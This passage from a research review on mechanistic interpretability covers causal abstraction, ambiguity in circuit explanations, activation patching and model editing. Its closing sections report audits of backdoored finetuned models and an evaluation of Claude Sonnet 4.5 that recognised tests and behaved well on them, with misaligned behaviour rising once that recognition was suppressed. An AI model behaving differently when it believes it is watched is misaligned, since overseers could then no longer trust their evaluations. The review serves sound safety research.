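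Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. One problem is rescaling by the final normalisation, which also causes part of self-repair. When Drori held the normalisation scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. However, Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with means, as Gao and colleagues had done. Using means might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests that use resampled activations.

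Most of the individual weights in sparse models are still hard to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights and had a language model write a rule for where the removal mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and computed

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

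If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.002, the rule recovers 0.8 of the increase. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 0.75 while covering no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 0.25. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed on new text. The figure was 9.6 per cent for a sparse model trained on stories, 1.5 per cent for its dense counterpart and 0.4 per cent for a small Pythia model. Sparse training helped a lot, but the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

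### From built networks to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing, ordinary dense model and connected the two with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They trained the pair so that a run could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model has directions with the expected effects, but not that it computes those signals in the same steps as the sparse model. Training the sparse model to imitate the dense one's activations could produce the same result.

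Built-in mechanisms are also much easier to distinguish from the rest of the network than the ones researchers find in ordinary models. In the InterpBench model for indirect objects, patching the median component of the circuit changed the answer 99 per cent of the time, and patching components outside it almost never did. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement in GPT-2 small, leaving out the first MLP. Patching components in the hand-found circuit changed the answer 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for the others, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. A method that finds the circuit in the InterpBench model may therefore still fail in GPT-2 small, where the difference in effects is much smaller.

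The builders also chose the units. InterpBench fixes the roles of whole heads and MLPs but not how they work inside, so it can't test whether a smaller part would be a better unit. In the indirect-object model, each step takes up an entire layer. Unlike GPT-2, these networks were trained to follow a chosen division into parts, and a method that finds the parts has recovered that division. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail on such simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. That is a reasonable presumption, but EAP may have failed because these networks have unusually small gradients.

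## What theory says about uniqueness

Gupta and colleagues could check their InterpBench networks against a program because they had trained each network to follow one. To run a similar check on an ordinary trained network, researchers start with an algorithm they suspect it follows. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and see whether the two outputs agree. If the outputs agree for every change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. But passing this test identifies the network's units of computation only if no other algorithm or choice of parts would also pass.

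### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes an intermediate sum, S = x + y, and then adds z. To test it, a researcher needs a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Here, it maps the activation at some location L to the value of S.

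The test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction of the result. Suppose the main input is (1, 2, 3) and a second input is (4, 5, 7).

1. In the algorithm, S is 9 on the second input. Setting S to 9 while processing the main input gives 9 + 3 = 12.
2. In the network, the researcher copies the activation at L from the run on the second input into the run on the main input.
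3. If L carries x + y, the network also outputs 12. If L carries y + z instead, it outputs 1 + 12 = 13, and if L has no effect, it outputs 6 as usual.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. An accuracy of 1 means they agreed on every pair tested.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares five hypotheses of this kind in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At a given layer, the network might still hold the three numbers separately, might have added any one of the three pairs, or might already have the total.

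More than one of these hypotheses can have perfect accuracy at the same layer. Suppose a layer has three neurons that store x, y and z, and the next step adds them all. Let the first input be (1, 2, 3) and the second (4, 5, 7). Copying the first two neurons from the second input gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as if the network had added x and y first. Copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as if it had added y and z first. Both hypotheses pass on every pair of inputs, although the layer hasn't added anything yet. A researcher could discover this by copying the first neuron alone, which gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Replacing x by itself would be impossible if the layer carried only x + y and z. Passing an interchange test therefore shows that the network can be controlled through a variable, but not that it computes the variable as a separate step.

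### Learning where a variable is

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best method for locating variables in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, learns a subspace for a variable that may not line up with any set of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, describes the usual form. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k, and the method trains a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention replaces only the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

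h_new = h_main + R Rᵀ(h_second − h_main).

Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that saw two pairs of objects and had to say whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained matching objects or neither did. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers couldn't match this algorithm to separate sets of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer.

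### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested uniqueness by brute force. They trained networks small enough that they could list candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They found that explanations could fail to be unique in four ways:

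- Different circuits gave the right answers. After removing everything else, 85 different parts of the network still computed XOR perfectly.
- The same circuit had different interpretations. There were on average about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons of each circuit.
- Different algorithms matched the same network. The researchers tried "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and both had an interchange accuracy of 1.
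- The same algorithm matched different neurons. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect placements.

A neuron that computes A + B is an example of the second kind of ambiguity. Like the features in an attribution graph, it acts as an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and as an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5, but here the researcher sets the threshold by deciding which values count as "on".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one perfect placement of an algorithm. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a network trained on many tasks is less ambiguous than its size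 suggests.

The count of 85 circuits depends partly on a lenient test. The test removed everything outside the circuit and checked only the answers, and a network with spare neurons will usually have many parts that pass. The results for algorithms are harder to dismiss because they come from interchange interventions. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so two explanations could disagree on at most 16 pairs of inputs. The first kind of ambiguity isn't limited to logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part they could search.

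### Aligning any network with any algorithm

DAS only rotates the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
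- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, there is some set of activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every activation vector identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can read any variable of the algorithm from the vector. If every output can be produced by some vector, the map can also translate any combination of patched variables into a vector that produces the output the algorithm requires. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally make.

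A map that exists in principle may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn such maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm recorded in one internal variable whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA, then used that variable to choose the name. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. Random networks can't do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the map itself must have supplied the behaviour it was supposed to locate.

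Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their interchange accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100 per cent only at the end of training, while the flexible map's was near 100 per cent throughout. But the linear maps' interchange accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

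The nonlinear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. On the task with two pairs of objects, no map could match a small network to an algorithm that first copies one of the objects and then does everything else in one step. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that wasn't flexible enough.

### A dormant pathway

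Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change the output in the expected way even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce the output.

For a patch to work, the direction's value must differ between the two inputs, and changing it must be able to affect the output. A direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x using three hidden units:

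h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third varies with the input and affects the output. Suppose we patch the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference equally over the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit instead would also give an output of 5.

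An MLP has plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction that carries the position of the names in the indirect-object task. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage by which patching reduced the logit difference. A figure above 100 means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

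| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8.0 | 123.6 |

For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if the name mover heads' queries couldn't read it. The direction in the stream passes all three tests. Most of the effect of the direction in the MLP comes from a part that nothing reads, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. They expect similar directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They therefore recommend using DAS on the stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch, and checking the result with other experiments.

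Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test would also reject directions that everyone accepts. In the toy network, the direction of the third unit is (0, 0, 1). Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

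This figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as using this vector rescaled to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect and gives 5, although the reply says it would make the loss larger. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has a single output and whatever remains of any direction points the same way. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling.

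Both sides accept that the toy network can be described in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if its hidden layer is rotated, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in GPT-2 an illusion because a rotation that made it carry the signal would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Their argument therefore assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. They defend this assumption by pointing out that heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, since a random MLP can't have learned to represent the names' position.

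Wu and colleagues also argue that patching the MLP direction had too little effect to count as a success that needs explaining. It changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied DAS to the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

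The same issue affects Wu and colleagues' own results. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an interchange accuracy of about 70 per cent for name position, while no single head in that layer scored above zero. They conclude that the information is distributed across heads. But accuracy counts only changed answers, so a head that moved the logit difference halfway would also score zero.

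### Causes, working parts and rocks

Interchange tests fit the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. On this account, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, and a good explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. An abstraction with perfect accuracy correctly predicts what would have happened in many such cases. But Woodward's account is about which variables make a difference, and researchers can apply it to any variables they define.

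The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does should change the part. In neural networks, patching tests the first condition. A researcher can test the second by giving the network a different task or input and checking whether the part's activation changes.

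This test is stricter than patching alone, but it doesn't exclude the illusory direction in the toy network. Changing the input changes the activation along that direction because the first unit varies with the input, and changing the activation along that direction changes the output because the second unit affects the output. Craver's test also applies only to things that are already parts of the mechanism, so it presupposes a division of the network and can't be used to choose one.

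The theorem by Sutter and colleagues resembles older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost anything implements almost any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of distinct physical states. If we label the first state with the first step of a program, the second with the second, and so on, the rock has "run" the program. David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation, including what would happen in other circumstances. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is stronger than the old arguments because the mappings it constructs also satisfy causal requirements.

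Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after some permitted change of variables. They accept that if every change of variables is permitted, almost every network implements almost every algorithm that gives the right answers. They see no contradiction in this, since each mapping would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms.

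They deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation. They compare two methods for the two-pair task. The first compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. The second compares the objects in pair 1 but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without a separate variable for pair 2. That variable can be recovered, because pair 2 matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the result for pair 1 (both yes or both no). So the second method implements the first after a change of variables. But setting the recovered variable may require replacing several of the network's functions at once, and few people would say the two methods are the same.

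Geiger and colleagues explain this intuition by noting that researchers usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, rather than only to describe one network on a fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child has a general step for "these two are the same", that step should also work for arrows. A mapping tailored to the observed inputs gives no reason to expect such generalization.

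This is a good reply to the claim that causal abstraction is useless, but accepting it means giving up the idea that passing the test is enough to identify a network's units. It also relies on their remark that the strange mappings were hard to learn. They were hard to learn for one algorithm on the task with two pairs, but not for the algorithm for the indirect-object task, which matched even random networks.

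### Linearity, simplicity and new inputs

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the Pythia experiment this restriction made interchange accuracy track what the model had learned. The main objection is that some networks don't store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol in a vector's direction and its place in a sequence in the vector's size. They know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear map, so linearity may be a reasonable assumption for those models. But the restriction doesn't make explanations unique, because both the dormant pathway and the two ways of adding three numbers involve only linear operations.

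Another option is to prefer simpler explanations. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an unresolved debate about probes, where a more powerful probe is more accurate but may be computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it has one more node than an entirely different one.

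Testing on new inputs is the most useful restriction, because it exposed the nonlinear maps that had only memorised names. It also addresses a problem described in the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, in which an abstraction passes on the tested inputs but attributes the output to the wrong cause. The transcoder that computed 2x₁ instead of x₁ + x₂ had the same kind of error, which only inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ can expose. Some ambiguities remain, however many new inputs are tested. In the layer that stores x, y and z, for example, both accounts of the intermediate sum are linear, simple and correct for all numbers.

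### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share a mechanism, whatever it may be, which avoids having to choose one explanation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they alter the components outside the first network's circuit, which gives a variant that should have the same mechanism. They then check whether the first network's activations are more similar to the variant's or to the second network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. They repeat this with the two networks' roles reversed. If the networks share a mechanism, the variant should be closer about half the time in each direction. The resulting score, called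 congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer.

They tested the method on six hand-designed ways to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each. Four of the designs sort the numbers and two count them. Congruity was high between networks with the same design. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in them.

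The first experiment is good evidence that activations can reveal a difference in mechanism even when the outputs are the same. For the language models, however, Sun and Toneva needed to know the circuits in advance to decide which components they could safely alter. If the circuits were incomplete, the variants might not share the original mechanism. Even if two networks do share a mechanism, there may be more than one way to divide it into parts.

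### Relative units and rival units

One of two possible interpretations of these results is that a network has different units at different levels of description. A processor can be described as transistors, logic gates or adders, and these descriptions are compatible because the finer ones explain the coarser ones. The two accounts of the intermediate sum are compatible in the same way, since both follow from the fact that the layer stores x, y and z. Similarly, the neuron that can be called an OR gate or an AND gate counts, at a finer level, how many inputs are 1. Many of Méloux and colleagues' circuits may also be partial descriptions of a network with redundant parts.

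In Sun and Toneva's theory, an interpretation is relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They distinguish it from an algorithm, which does not depend on that choice, because they found that defining equivalence without a chosen level gave absurd results. If units are relative only in this sense, the claim "this head is a unit" is incomplete until it names the level.

The other possibility is that incompatible divisions fit all the evidence equally well even at one level. Méloux and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity by holding both the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Rotating the axes of a neural network's residual stream can create this ambiguity, because no finer set of coordinates is available to determine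 which axes are real. Naming a level doesn't resolve it. A researcher who prefers one set of axes needs another reason, such as how earlier components write to the stream or how the network behaves after more training, and different reasons may favour different axes.

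## Whether located parts can be edited or used to predict behaviour

Editing gives more practical evidence about where a computation happens. If tracing has found the weights that store a fact, changing them should change the fact, and changing other weights should work less well. Meng and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they followed their tracing experiments with edits to a single MLP. The edits worked, but later studies found that edits elsewhere often work too.

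### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the last token of the subject form a vector k, the key. The matrix turns the key into an output v = Wk, which should contain what the model knows about the subject. To replace a fact, ROME does the following:

1. It records k for the subject.
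2. It uses gradient descent to find an output v* that would make the model give the new answer.
3. It changes W so that k produces v*.

The simplest such change is

W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W_new by k gives v*, and any key at right angles to k gives the same output as before. ROME also uses statistics about other subjects' keys to change their outputs as little as possible.

In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, because tracing effects averaged over many facts pointed to the early-to-middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing also predicts the best layer for each individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and for many of them the effect was largest outside the usual editing range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured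 success by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

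ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation explained by the choice of layer must come from edits failing at the last layer. At the other layers, there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the high scores also mean that a successful edit does little to confirm a location, because edits can succeed at almost any layer.

### Other kinds of edit

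Tracing restores a true answer after noise has damaged the prompt, whereas ROME edits the model to give a false answer to an undamaged prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing task that are closer to tracing. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Editing task | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Raise the probability of "Sweden" |
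| Tracing reversal | Raise the probability of the answer the model gives when noise corrupts the subject |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Raise the probability of "Spain" when noise corrupts the subject |

They ran all five tasks with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads the edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in editing success, and the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship was for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Even in that case, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result for each fact.

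Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing does not help to choose which layer to edit. They do not reject tracing, because in their view it shows where a normal run carries information about a fact, which is a different matter from where a change can alter the answer. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the logit of "Spain", and an edit makes layer 6 add 5 to the logit of "Sweden". The model now answers "Sweden" because the edit outweighs the stored fact, even though layer 16 still adds 3 to "Spain".

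This reply defends tracing, but it also removes a common way of confirming it. If tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit is not evidence of where the fact was stored. Tracing may still be useful at a coarser level. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

### Shared locations in diffusion models

Park and Jo tested the link again in 2026 by editing masked diffusion models, where causal tracing had found the same site as in ordinary language models. They used MEMIT to change 500 facts at once. In both of their main diffusion models, edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked at the first, and worked much less well after the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by directly measuring how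 well edits worked.

Editing the shared location worked for one-token answers in both kinds of model, but as answers grew longer, performance fell much more sharply in the diffusion models. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", for example, the method optimises the edit with both words masked. While generating, the model may fill in one word first and then have to predict the other from a half-filled answer, which the optimisation never included. When Park and Jo included half-filled answers in the optimisation, editing of longer answers largely recovered.

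The failure therefore came from how the edit was trained, not where it was placed. A failed edit can mislead researchers about location as much as a successful one can. The usual test set, CounterFact, had also hidden the problem, because about 98 per cent of its answers were single tokens for one of the diffusion models.

### Edits at random heads

An edit can be misleading evidence for localization even when it changes only a tiny part of the network and works as well as any edit could. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed such a case.

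They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To each selected head's output, they then added a vector pointing from its average activation on false answers to its average on truthful ones. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. For comparison, they made the same kind of edit at 16 random heads, repeating this for 16 random sets. These edits were much less effective and often did nothing noticeable.

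That comparison seems to favour the selected heads, but the edit and the selection used the same activations. A head with a poor probe would also tend to get a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, by raising the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones. The trained edit changes the residual stream r after a layer to

r_new = r + (a · o) Σ_h W_h b_h.

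Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training determines the vectors a and b_h, except that b_h is set to zero for every head outside the selected set.

With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as an edit that could use any head, but the random sets often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the unrestricted edit. None of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample was typical, about 200 heads in the model would each match the unrestricted edit.

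The edit is not strictly confined to a single head, because its strength, a · o, depends on every head in the layer. The result is still a serious objection to using edits as evidence of location, since a trained edit can produce a behaviour through a head with no special connection to it. The heads with accurate probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of prewritten answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" rather than for what it writes, but they do not consider this rigorous evidence.

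Training matters here because it lets an edit create something new. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers took the "California" features from another prompt rather than training a vector to produce "Sacramento", so success depended more on what the network already did with those features.

### Edits aimed at fact lookup

Rewriting one answer is also an easy test, because an edit can change the model's output while leaving the old fact elsewhere in the network. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used harder tests on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that some locations were better to edit than others. Many of their edits concerned which sport an athlete plays.

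Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages of recall. In the lookup stage, MLPs add the athlete's sport to the representation of the name. In the extraction stage, later components turn that information into an answer. Because many facts share the same extraction components, they expected methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, to be biased towards those components. To find the lookup stage for athletes, they trained probes to predict the sport at each layer and chose the MLPs in layers where accuracy rose quickly.

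Probes were impractical for the more varied facts in CounterFact, so the researchers used path patching in two steps. First they found the heads and MLPs with large direct effects on the answer's logit. Then they looked for the MLPs that affected the logit most through those components. This method still measures influence on the output, but only along routes that fit a hypothesis about how recall works.

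Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the chosen components to give false answers, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal across most of the methods they compared. Three tests favoured editing the lookup MLPs:

- Multiple-choice questions: the new sport carried over to this format much better than with other edits, by more than 40 per cent.
- Relearning: after retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes, the model recovered about 20 per cent of the forgotten information about the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, it recovered up to 63 per cent.
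- Probes: after edits guided by output effects, probes on early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. They found it much less often after lookup edits.

The probe test is the least independent of the three, because probes had also helped to choose the lookup layers. The other two are good evidence that the lookup MLPs supply information that the model uses to answer several forms of question. However, when the task was to replace one sport with golf for everyone who played it, most choices of components performed about equally. Relearning was informative only for the athletes edited individually, because on CounterFact it recovered little after any of the edits.

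Guo and colleagues present their findings as a reply to Hase and colleagues, and the two sets of results are compatible. Many layers can be edited to override the answer to one prompt, but fewer can be edited to change the fact in a way that survives a new format or retraining. However, Guo and colleagues identified whole MLP layers, so their successful edits are evidence for a stage of processing and not for a particular set of units within it.

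### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and auditing aids

Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons are useful without any extra training or labelled examples. They chose neurons by the text that activated them, by automatic descriptions, and by what the neurons contributed to the output. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search made the selection. They compared the neurons with other tools on three kinds of task:

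| Use | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering behaviour by adding a neuron's output vector | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing finetuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

Shone and Dunlap audited finetuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reused functions that neurons already had from pretraining. This gives neurons an advantage over a newly learned dictionary, because an auditor can directly compare the same neuron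 in both models.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge, much like a backdoor, instead of removing it. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that a model can stop giving an answer while keeping the underlying information.

The three uses differ in how strongly they support claims about units. A detector only has to be active at the right times, and a good probe can do that without affecting the output. Steering does test an effect on the output. Its success is also harder to dismiss than that of Wang and Veitch's trained edits, because a neuron's output vector comes from the model's own weights. But someone still selected the neurons for what they seemed to write, and pushing the model towards a behaviour with a neuron's vector doesn't show that the model normally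 uses that neuron to produce it.

A plausible description of a part also doesn't always predict whether editing it will change the output. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five learned features. The features in each group looked similar by the usual descriptions, but only one changed the answer to a given prompt when the researchers reversed its activation. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to promote words related to blue, but the text that most activated one of them, and that feature's effects on later features, turned out not to be specific to blue. The researchers chose these groups because their members behaved differently, so the groups don't show how often descriptions fail.

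### Judging interpretability by its uses

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that usefulness should be the main test of interpretability research. The company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem in current models that tracks progress on a more important one, and trying the simplest methods first.

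Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, largely because it recognised the tests and behaved well in response. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders, the product of years of work on finding cleaner directions, did no better.

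The team draws a similar lesson from its own 2024 research on autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew what level of error would be good enough for any purpose. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and the tests showed this was mostly false. Autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal in a model trained to have one.

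Proxy tasks can also test understanding. If a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction should make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Google DeepMind's team counts such predictions as useful feedback even when they have no immediate application, but warns that people can optimise too narrowly for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

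Critics worry about what this standard would discourage. In the forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objects that major scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replies that most progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that wins that comparison will survive, whether or not it produces understanding.

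Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved in this direction too. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to decompose networks completely into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

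A team can adopt this standard without deciding which units are real. The Sonnet 4.5 audit worked even though the researchers' understanding of the model was highly incomplete, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. Steering cannot settle which units are real, because adding one combined vector has the same effect as adding its parts together, as with the earlier features for "blue", "square" and "blue square". Adding the parts one at a time would show whether each has its own effect, but a network can respond separately to two vectors that it normally produces in one step.
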